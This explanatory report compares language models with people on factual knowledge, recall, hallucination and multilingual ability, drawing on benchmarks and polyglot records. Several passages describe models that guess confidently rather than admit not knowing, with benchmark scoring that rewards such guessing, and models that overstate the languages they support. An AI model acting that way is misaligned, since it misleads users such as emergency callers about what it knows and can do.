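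People were better than the AI agents at knowing when to answer. On the tossups, 20.0 percent of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4 percent of the agents'. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat. An agent buzzed at once and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its teammates then asked to mute it, which the rules allowed. Eight of the nine teams scored more by sometimes muting their AI teammates than they would have by letting them play throughout.

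The models' explanations could also go wrong in odd ways. Asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered "carbon" with 93 percent confidence. The human team had already given the correct answer, nitrogen, and stayed with it.

A rematch with the models of late 2026 would probably be much more one-sided. Some of the agents in 2025 ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both scored below 5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and the best current models are far ahead of them on every test of knowledge discussed here. This prediction is uncertain because the weaknesses that the question writers exploited, such as buzzing too early on a vivid but misleading clue, have more to do with judgment than with memory. Astra's hallucination rate of 59 percent suggests that current models can still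 guess when they should not answer.

### Guessing the next word

In pre-training, language models learn to predict the next token, a task people are surprisingly bad at. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to guess how passages of web text continued. In a separate experiment, participants judged which of two possible continuations was more likely, which let the researchers estimate the probabilities that people assign to words. In both experiments, the participants did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

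Part of the models' advantage is factual memory, since web text is full of names, dates and places that many readers don't know. The passages can be about anything, so the reader is constantly outside their own field, like the expert who has to answer questions in 49 other fields. Models also benefit from having learned patterns that have little to do with facts, such as the stock phrases of news reports, the layout of web pages and the relative frequency of near-synonyms, which few people have had a reason to learn.

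Models clearly beat human participants at predicting the next word of a text. This comparison favors models more than any other, since they have practised the task trillions of times, while people hardly practise it and aren't employed to do it. The result supports the claim that models have absorbed more about text than any person has, but a doctor who is bad at predicting how a medical article continues may still be a very good doctor.

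### How would a single person do?

Nobody seems to have taken all of AA-Omniscience or Humanity's Last Exam, but we can be fairly sure that anyone who did would score below the top model. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, and biology and medicine another 11 percent. No mathematician could answer all of the mathematics questions, let alone the ones about medicine, but even someone who answered every question in these subjects correctly, and none of the others, would score 52 percent, below the top model's 54.8 percent.

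The same kind of calculation works for AA-Omniscience. If its 42 topics had equal weight, a person with perfect recall in 28 of them would get 67 percent, a little less than Claude Fable 5.1. Most people need years to become an expert in one topic. So the best models very likely recall more across these fields than any person alive, although no one has measured this.

It is much harder to tell whether language models also know more than specialists do about the specialists' own fields. Experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam, but each contributor chose their own subject and had as much time and as many books as they liked. The answer key therefore combines the knowledge of many experts who could look things up, and it is little evidence of how well one chemist could answer another chemist's questions from memory. Experts with PhDs got only 65 percent on GPQA Diamond, a narrower set of science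 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.

Some of the questions in AA-Omniscience would be too hard for most specialists as well. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. The answer is Faulkner County, but a lawyer could practice successfully in Arkansas without knowing that. I expect a good model to beat the average specialist on questions like these. But a lawyer might match or beat the model on facts that lawyers use every week, and would be much less likely to invent a case.

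The tests use questions that models find difficult, which makes models look worse beside people than they would on an ordinary sample of facts. The questions also have short written answers, which makes models look better, because much of what a specialist knows never appears in that form. For example, an experienced nurse can often see that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it, but neither test has a question about that.

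An experiment could settle at least the part about written facts. AA-Omniscience originally had about 143 questions on each of 42 topics, and a specialist could answer one topic's questions in a day or two. If 42 specialists each answered the questions on their own topic from memory, with the same instruction to admit when they don't know, their combined score could be compared with the model's 68 percent.

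## Stored facts, recalled facts and false answers

A test like AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered correctly, but not why it failed. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact in its weights but failed to recall it for that question. Similarly, a person who can't name the capital of Australia may never have learned it, or may know it well enough to pick out Canberra at once from a list of four cities.

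A model has encoded a fact if the fact is stored in its weights. It recalls the fact if it produces it when asked, and recognizes the fact if it can pick it out from several options. People find recognition easier than recall. An article from the American teachers' union AFT (2015) reports that people had lost about 28 percent of what they had learned on a later recall test, but only 16 percent on a multiple-choice test.

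### Testing what a model has stored

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of a model like GPT-5, and even with access, nobody can simply read facts off them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model has encoded a fact by recreating the conditions of pre-training. They give the model the text that leads up to the fact and check whether the model supplies it.

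Their test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, using Google Search to discard any with more than one answer. One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two questions test whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage after the words "along with bassist". In the other, it has to answer a direct question that replaces the passage's last sentence.

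Four more questions omit the passage to test recall. Two ask for the bassist's name, one in formal wording and one in casual, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times with reasoning and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. A model passes a question if it is right more often than wrong. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions without reasoning, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts, were:

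| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

(The rows leave out the few facts that a model had not encoded but worked out by reasoning.)

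Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 95 percent. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With reasoning, these shares fell to 11 and 12 percent. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now using knowledge rather than acquiring it.

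The definitions create part of this gap, because passing one question out of two is easier than passing four out of four. A model that names the bassist but not the band doesn't count as knowing the fact. On questions like the one about the bassist, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of the facts it had encoded, even without reasoning. The passages also average more than 100 words, so a good model might sometimes guess the answer from clues in the passage without having stored it.

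Testing models on facts from Wikipedia also favors them, since developers train on it and many other websites repeat its contents. GPT-5 recalled 84 percent of the WikiProfile facts when it could reason, but answered only 39 percent of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Its weights may contain nearly everything in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles but lack much of what specialists know.

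### Rare facts

In 2022 and 2023, Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues found that models did badly on facts that few documents mention. Researchers usually concluded that the models had not stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. But it directly recalled 63 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85 percent of the popular ones.

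So a large model that gets a rare fact wrong may well have stored it. The older explanation, that the model never stored the fact, still holds for small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which had encoded far fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones. It probably also holds for facts much rarer than those on little-visited Wikipedia pages, such as the location of a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case, which may appear in only a handful of documents.

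### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

To find out why, they trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model supplied the right name 97 percent of the time when given the description, which came first in the training sentences, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. Models could answer in the reverse direction when the statement was in the prompt, so they were able to draw the inference but had not drawn it during training.

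Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. Training on that sentence makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after the description, but does not require the network to predict the description from the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80 percent, while Llama, trained to predict the next token, scored zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more text does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text a developer collects. In the paper's experiments, models did better when they were also trained on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

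The effect is much weaker on WikiProfile. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse, and reasoning narrowed the gap to two points. On the multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

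The multiple-choice results show that the models have stored the facts, but not that they have stored them in both directions. The reversed question about Bobby Paterson lists "Love and Money" among the options, so a model can start from each band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which requires only the original link. The invented facts in the 2023 experiment also appeared in only one order, whereas other websites may state a Wikipedia fact in either order. The new result therefore shows that a model can fail a reversed question even though it has stored the fact, but it does not contradict the 2023 experiment.

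People also find some sequences, such as the alphabet, harder to recall in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people fail as completely as GPT-3 did.

### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning helps models answer WikiProfile questions, which is surprising because none of the questions requires a chain of deductions. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, which would not happen if reasoning merely gave them more varied guesses.

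Calderon and colleagues think that the intermediate text supplies context that the question lacks. A model asked where Oasis played their first show might first write about the band's early days in Manchester, which could help it recall the name of the Boardwalk club. People do something similar when a name is on the tip of their tongue. This explanation also fits DeepSeek's finding that longer reasoning did little to make up for a smaller model's lack of knowledge, since reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

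Models therefore can't show their full breadth and full speed at the same time. When GPT-5 answers immediately, it can recall about a quarter fewer of these facts than when it reasons first.

### Storage in brains and models

In 1986, Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated that human long-term memory holds about a billion bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that Landauer measured how much people remember instead of guessing at the capacity of the brain's parts.

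Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, took a similar approach to language models. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained models of various sizes on them. They then calculated the least information a model must hold to reproduce the birth dates, employers and other details as accurately as it did. With enough training, the models stored about two bits per weight. For an open model with a trillion weights, this gives:

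1 trillion weights × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits

2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits = 2,000

On these figures, the model could store 2,000 times as much as a person remembers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, which would raise the ratio to 3,600.

Ordinary training probably falls far short of this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored two bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only one bit when it appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, storage of the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a further factor of 20.

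WikiProfile offers a rough check on the figure of two bits per weight. At that rate, Gemma 3 27B could hold 54 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, yet Gemma had not encoded 23 percent of the WikiProfile facts. Even at a twentieth of a bit per weight, the trillion-weight model would hold 50 billion bits, 50 times Landauer's figure.

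The human side of the comparison is even less certain. Landauer estimated how much people have retained, while two bits per weight is the most a model could retain. People also remember skills such as riding a bicycle, which are hard to measure in bits. Estimates of the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, run from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If each synapse stored one bit, a brain would hold between 5 and 500 times as much as the model. But the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. A large model can very likely store more sentence-length facts than a person can, but nobody can say with confidence how many times more.

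### Why models guess

A model that can't recall a fact often gives a false answer instead of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace false answers partly to pre-training. A network can learn spelling because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from another's. It learns from many biographies that a date follows "was born on", even when it hasn't learned the right date. This would happen even if the training text had no errors.

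Their proof treats the model as a classifier that has to separate valid statements from false ones. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of misclassification. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this leads to a simpler rule:

share of false answers ≳ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This estimate applies to a model that has only been pre-trained, whose probabilities roughly match those of the text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

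Kalai and colleagues argue that models go on guessing because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only if:

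p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent if a wrong answer loses three points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues listed in 2025, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

Such scores influence which methods and models developers choose. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This produced fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which adds to the pressure to answer rather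 than abstain.

The experiment shows that the usual scores favor guessing, but it doesn't show how many of today's false answers result from this preference. Facts that appear only once can't be the whole explanation either, because more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's failures on WikiProfile involved facts it had encoded.

### People also misremember

A language model can know more than a person does even though it invents some of its answers. A blind guess at an exact name or date is almost never right, so most of the correct answers on a test like AA-Omniscience must come from something the model has stored.

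People also give many false answers. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, Coane and Umanath (2021) put 421 questions to groups of older Americans, who could reply that they didn't know or didn't remember. On average, 33 percent of the replies were right, 20 percent were wrong, 11 percent were "don't remember" and 36 percent were "don't know", so 38 percent of the answers they gave were wrong. By AA-Omniscience's formula, their hallucination rate was 30 percent, between Gemini 4 Carbon's 11 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent, though the models' questions were much harder.

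Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about a scoring rule equivalent to losing three points per error. All four scored below zero on a set of factual questions, so they would have done better by never answering. With 33 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions, the older adults would have scored 33 − 3 × 20 = −27 under the same rule, although nobody had warned them of a penalty.

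Experts also make confident mistakes in their own field. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* reports a survey of about 200 doctors training in anaesthesiology. They got 81 percent of the items right and chose "I do not know" only 4 percent of the time. Half confidently gave at least one wrong answer. Their confidence was still informative, because they were right 91 percent of the time when they were confident and 63 percent when they were not. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* cites research showing that people are often overconfident about general knowledge, but it predicts that they will judge their own answers better on general knowledge questions than on trick problems.

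The objection is therefore wrong about how much models know, but it does give some reason for caution in relying on them. We can often tell from a person's profession or hesitation that they don't know a subject well. A doctor asked about a contract will probably suggest asking a lawyer, but a model may write about the contract as fluently as about an illness, whether or not it has the facts.

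## Number of languages: models and human polyglots

The questions in AA-Omniscience are all in English, so the scores give no evidence about the second advantage of language models, the number of languages they handle. A chatbot can switch from Welsh to Tamil mid-conversation, which very few people can do. The relevant human comparison is with hyperpolyglots, people who know a very large number of languages. Counting a hyperpolyglot's languages is nearly as hard as counting a model's, because the total depends on whether knowing a language means recognizing it, reading it, chatting in it or drafting a contract in it.

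### The human record

The most famous hyperpolyglot is Giuseppe Mezzofanti (1774–1849), a cardinal from Bologna. His biographer, the Irish priest Charles William Russell, concluded that he spoke 72 languages to varying degrees. According to Erard's *How Extreme Multilingualism Reveals the Limits of Measuring Language Ability*, Thomas Watts, who reputedly knew 50 languages himself, put the total at 60 or 61. Russell later accepted that figure, excluding languages in which Mezzofanti knew only some vocabulary and basic grammar. *Alla scoperta dei casi estremi di plurilinguismo individuale* (Murrmann, 2017) gives a stricter count of 38 languages that he spoke almost perfectly, with about 40 more that he could read and understand but not speak.

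Russell witnessed only part of this himself. He once heard Mezzofanti converse easily in seven languages, and another time watched him answer a crowd of at least 10 or 12 foreign students without hesitating. The students had also recited poems in 42 languages, but Mezzofanti had apparently seen many of them beforehand. He may have needed to know less of some languages than his admirers assumed. Lagerfeld, in *A Genius for Languages*, points out that a priest can hear confession with a stock of standard phrases and still be unable to follow a conversation about politics.

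The totals for Emil Krebs (1867–1930), a German diplomat, vary even more. Murrmann cites counts of 32 languages from one writer, 68 from Krebs's wife, and 90 and 100 from the titles of two works about him. Krebs himself separated the languages he could translate into from those he could only translate out of. Ken Hale, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar distinction. Colleagues told stories of how fast he picked up languages, but he reportedly said he spoke only three (English, Spanish and the Australian language Warlpiri) and could only say things in the others.

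Vaughn Smith, a carpet cleaner in Maryland, is alive, so his abilities are easier to check. CBS News' *Meet the carpet cleaner who can speak 24 languages* reports that The Washington Post verified he can at least hold a conversation in 24 languages. He thinks he has learned more than 40. Conversations with Tyler's *Vaughn Smith on Life as a Hyperpolyglot (Ep. 159)* describes him as fluent in eight, with a beginner's grasp of at least 36. In 1990, a man from the Shetland Islands won a "Polyglot of Europe" contest with 22 languages. The two totals that outsiders checked, 24 and 22, are far below the legendary ones.

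Even these people keep only some of their languages ready for use. Erard surveyed nearly 400 polyglots for a book, and most seemed to keep five to seven languages active at a time, letting the others lapse and reviewing them when needed.

Scientists have studied hyperpolyglots' brains more carefully than their proficiency. For *Functional characterization of the language network of polyglots and hyperpolyglots* (2024), Malik-Moraleda and colleagues scanned 34 polyglots, 16 of whom knew ten or more languages. One participant spoke 54, according to the news report *Study of polyglots offers insight on brain's language processing*. The participants rated their own proficiency. With one exception, the brain's language areas responded more strongly to the languages a person knew best, which suggests that the ratings reflected real differences in proficiency. But we can't infer from them how well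 anyone would do on an exam in a thirtieth language.

### The languages a model claims

Models' lists of the languages they support are even less reliable than biographers' counts of the languages polyglots spoke. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models which languages they supported, using 20 different wordings of the question. Across all 20 replies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed 18 languages, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed 187. Single replies from Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording.

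The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed, and checked the results with language-identification software. Every model's list shrank, with Llama's falling from 183 languages to 134. English was the only language Llama both named and wrote successfully for all 20 wordings.

The claims could also be too low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite claimed the fewest languages, but it was the best of the five models at staying in the requested language on long texts in the languages with the least digital material. Nothing in a model's training requires it to keep an accurate list of its languages, and no major developer has released a complete list with its models.

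Even for languages that the models had already written successfully, they were more likely to report being able to write the language than to identify it correctly from a sentence. It would be very strange for a person to be able to write Estonian but not recognize it. Some of the models' errors may be less strange, because they had to give the exact language code and closely related languages are easy to confuse.

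The researchers also gave the models tasks in 203 languages, including writing short stories, translating, and writing code from instructions. The models were free to refuse, but they typically attempted more than 94 percent of the tasks, including many that they got wrong. This resembles their tendency to guess at facts.

GPT-5.4 translated best, scoring 45 into English and 35 out of English on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a reference translation. Krebs's distinction seems to hold for models too, since they appear to understand more languages than they can write well. The size of the gap is uncertain because overlap scores are hard to compare between languages with different grammars. An older translation system produced the non-English prompts, so the models may have received some garbled instructions in the rarest languages.

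### Translating there and back

Software may recognize a text as Hausa even if it is nonsense, so a better test is whether the meaning survives translation. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. A text passed if it scored at least 80, a common threshold for usable translation, so a single critical error failed it.

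The table gives the percentage of texts that passed on six of the eight chains, for the two models with the best overall results.

| Chain of languages | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 |
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0 | 90.5 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 |
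| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash's average pass rate fell from 97.0 percent on the chains of well-resourced languages to 59.2 percent on the last two chains, and Gemma's fell from 89.0 to 32.0 percent. Pass rates exaggerate the drop somewhat, because a text that scores 79 fails just like one that scores 10. The judge's marks out of 100 on the last two chains averaged 79.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 64.4 for Gemma.

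A chain is also much harsher than an ordinary translation. Each text goes through five translations, and errors build up. If a text had the same chance p of surviving each one, a pass rate of 40 percent would mean:

p × p × p × p × p = 0.40, so p ≈ 0.83

On this rough estimate, even the South American chain loses only about one text in six at each step. The loss surely varies between steps, and most of it probably occurs in translation into and out of Quechua and Guarani. Nobody has tested human translators on the same chains, and they would presumably lose some meaning too.

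In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), who work for the language services company RWS, tested 53 models on 29 languages besides English. Each text was translated into one language and straight back, rather than through a chain of languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average score for preserving meaning was 0.88 for German but only 0.29 for Fijian and 0.30 for Quechua. A language's score correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Maltese scored 0.74, much higher than its tiny share would suggest. Burkert and colleagues think this may be because it is an official language of the European Union, which pays for a great deal of translation.

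Results for rare languages go out of date quickly. The RWS test included models released between May 2024 and June 2026. From the oldest models to the newest, the average score for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while scores for well-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models scored about 0.74 on the ten least-resourced languages.

Some languages are also slower and more expensive for a model to write, because they take more tokens. The same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one company's tokenizer as with another's. These slower languages are also the ones where a model's breadth is most impressive.

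### Grammar

A translation can preserve the meaning of a text and still contain many grammatical mistakes. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models' grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

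The best of the models, Gemma 4 31B, was right 99 percent of the time in the seven languages with the most text on the web, and 98 percent in the next 38. It scored 88 percent in a middle group of 20 that includes Welsh, and 69 percent in the remaining 36. Someone who knew 37 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 69 percent. Some of those 36 languages, such as Gothic and Hittite, are dead, and few polyglots know them well either.

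These scores are for the model before its developer trained it to act as a chatbot. The chatbot version scored lower in every group, with 87 percent in the group of 38. Chen and Jumelet found similar drops in all six model families they tested, though the drop for Qwen 3.5 was only about a point. All the models have openly released weights and are modest in size, so larger ones may well do better.

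The RWS researchers set a much harder grammar test. For each of 30 languages, three professional linguists wrote sentences that test rules specific to that language, and kept those that at least two of five models got wrong. One sample Finnish sentence uses the incorrect form "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of "Thaimaahan". Half of the hardest sentences contained an error. The two best models judged about 68 percent of these hardest sentences correctly, and most models did no better than chance. On average, the models caught only 44 percent of the errors.

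The linguists chose these sentences because models got them wrong, so the scores are a misleading measure of everyday grammar. On sentences chosen without regard to difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the equivalent of about 97 percent correct. Native speakers often make many of the errors in the hard sentences, so a model that has learned from their writing will tend to accept them.

The RWS test has no human scores, but a Finnish copy editor would probably beat every model in Finnish. No one could sensibly take the test in all 30 languages, and even a hyperpolyglot would probably be guessing in most of them. Most of the hyperpolyglots Erard met had given up on speaking like a native. So a model that makes mistakes a Finn would notice may still have better grammar across the 30 languages than any person.

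### Answering in Thai, reasoning in English

Smith is said to dream in ten languages. Skorobogat and colleagues found that several models almost always write their reasoning tokens in English, even when the question and answer are in another language.

This makes the multilingual scores that developers report harder to interpret, since many come from mathematics problems or factual questions translated from English. Skorobogat and colleagues examined the errors that one Qwen model made on competition mathematics in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, the model had understood the question every time, and all its errors were failures of reasoning. Across six models, scores on the multilingual mathematics test closely followed scores on an English one. A high score on such a test shows that a model can read a problem in Thai, but it is very weak evidence of how well the model writes Thai.

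The language a model reasons in hardly matters for mathematics, but it may matter more when the meaning depends on the exact wording. The models in the round-trip test did worst on slang and other informal text, and reasoning first often made their results on it even worse, perhaps because they overcomplicated simple remarks.

Mukherjee and colleagues had seven copies of one model answer general knowledge questions together as a panel, with roles such as doctor, lawyer and historian. The panel got 75.0 percent right when every copy used English, and 67.5 percent when the copies used different languages, including Greek, Quechua and isiZulu. The copies also rated each other's answers, and nearly all of them gave lower ratings to answers in Quechua and isiZulu, whatever the task. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of poor understanding from those of poor teamwork, but it suggests that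 a model has less knowledge, or can use less of it, outside English.

### Learning a language from one book

Hyperpolyglots are remarkable for how they learn as well as how much they know. Mezzofanti reportedly found Mandarin difficult but still learned it in four months. Models normally need vast amounts of text to learn a language, so we might expect them to do badly with a language that has almost no text.

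In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested how well language models could translate Kalamang, a language that has fewer than 200 speakers, all in eastern Indonesia, and is almost absent from the web. The models received a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and a person studied the same material. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The person scored 51.6 and 57.0.

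In 2024, however, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The model could fit the whole book in its prompt and received no further training. This result shows that models can learn efficiently from text in their prompts.

It is less clear that the model learned the grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences, while the explanations of grammar added little. The human comparison is also based on a single learner, who was not an exceptional polyglot like Mezzofanti. That person could build on what they had learned, whereas the model has to be given the book again in the next conversation.

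Linguists have written grammars of many languages that hardly appear online. A model given these grammars could produce passable translations in more of these languages than anyone could learn in a lifetime.

### Culture and speech

Knowing a language usually involves knowing something about the people who speak it, such as what they consider rude or when "maybe" means "no". Models appear weaker at this than at vocabulary or basic grammar. In the RWS test, they lost the most meaning in sentences that depended on what the speaker implied. Skorobogat and colleagues designed a separate set of round-trip texts to be difficult, and on average only 35 percent of those with idioms and cultural metaphors passed. Mukherjee and colleagues write that models often apply the norms of English-speaking countries when writing in other languages.

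A polyglot who learned Finnish from Finns would probably avoid some of these mistakes. But not every hyperpolyglot has deep knowledge of dozens of cultures. Mezzofanti never left Italy, and someone who learns a twentieth language from flash cards may know less about its speakers than a model that has processed their newspapers.

People have a clearer advantage in speech. All the tests of models in this section use written text, while polyglots mostly talk. Smith also knows American Sign Language, which a text model can't use. Models also have little text to learn from in languages that are spoken but seldom written. Estimates of the number of languages in the world range from about 5,200 to 6,900, so even the 187 that GPT-5.4 claims would be less than 4 percent.

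### Supporting a language badly in an emergency

A city in Ohio introduced automatic translation for text messages to its emergency number, and the service was advertised as supporting 55 languages. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe visiting the emergency center with two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. Both colleagues had trouble using the service in their own languages.

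The system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area type in Latin letters. The colleague didn't know how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Both languages were on the list of 55, yet the system didn't support them in the form people would use in an emergency.

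Neither side could easily notice a translation mistake. The person texting was not told that a machine was translating and never saw the translation. The dispatcher saw the original message but usually couldn't read it. The staff had no evaluation data from the supplier, and no human translator checked the messages, even afterwards.

Court and colleagues could not establish what kind of model the service uses, and a test by two people on one visit is too small to give an error rate. A current chatbot might well handle Nepali written in Latin letters better. But the case shows how a long list of languages can mislead the people who buy a system. A local news report presented the service as a replacement for interpreters, although the city already provides interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 calls in 2024. Staff at the center prefer voice calls because they can hear distress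 and background noise.

The right comparison here is with an interpreter who speaks only Nepali and English. By a simple count, the model speaks 53 more languages than the interpreter, but a caller who speaks Nepali needs only Nepali. It would also help if models refused more often, since callers might then turn to an interpreter sooner.

### How the count shrinks

Both models and people count as knowing fewer languages under a stricter standard of proficiency. The figures below come from different tests and different models, so each row allows only a rough comparison.

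| What counts as knowing a language | Language models | Hyperpolyglots |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming it, or having studied it | 187 (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) | over 100 (Krebs, according to his wife) |
| Writing a recognizable sentence, or having a beginner's grasp | 134 (Llama 4 Maverick) | at least 36 (Smith) |
| Choosing the right word form about 95 percent of the time | about 45 (Qwen 3.5) | not measured |
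| Translating a text usably, or holding a conversation | at least 24 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 24 (Smith) |
| Working in it as a professional, or being fluent | not measured | 8 (Smith) |

The 24 languages counted for Gemini 3 Flash are English and the 23 others in the six chains where at least 93 percent of its texts passed. This is a minimum, because the test included few other well-resourced languages. It left out French, Dutch and Czech, and it included Spanish and Portuguese only in the chain with Quechua and Guarani. The grammar scores suggest the true figure is probably 45 or more. The texts included scientific abstracts and slang, which is much more than Smith needs for a conversation with a client, though he also has to speak and listen.

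Models clearly surpass every human in the number of languages they can handle for basic written use. Llama's 134 languages are well above even the 72 that Russell credited to Mezzofanti. Models very likely also lead in usable translation of ordinary texts. A model that manages this in 45 languages would easily beat Smith, and would also beat the 38 languages that Mezzofanti reportedly spoke almost perfectly, although nobody can now check how well he would have translated a scientific abstract.

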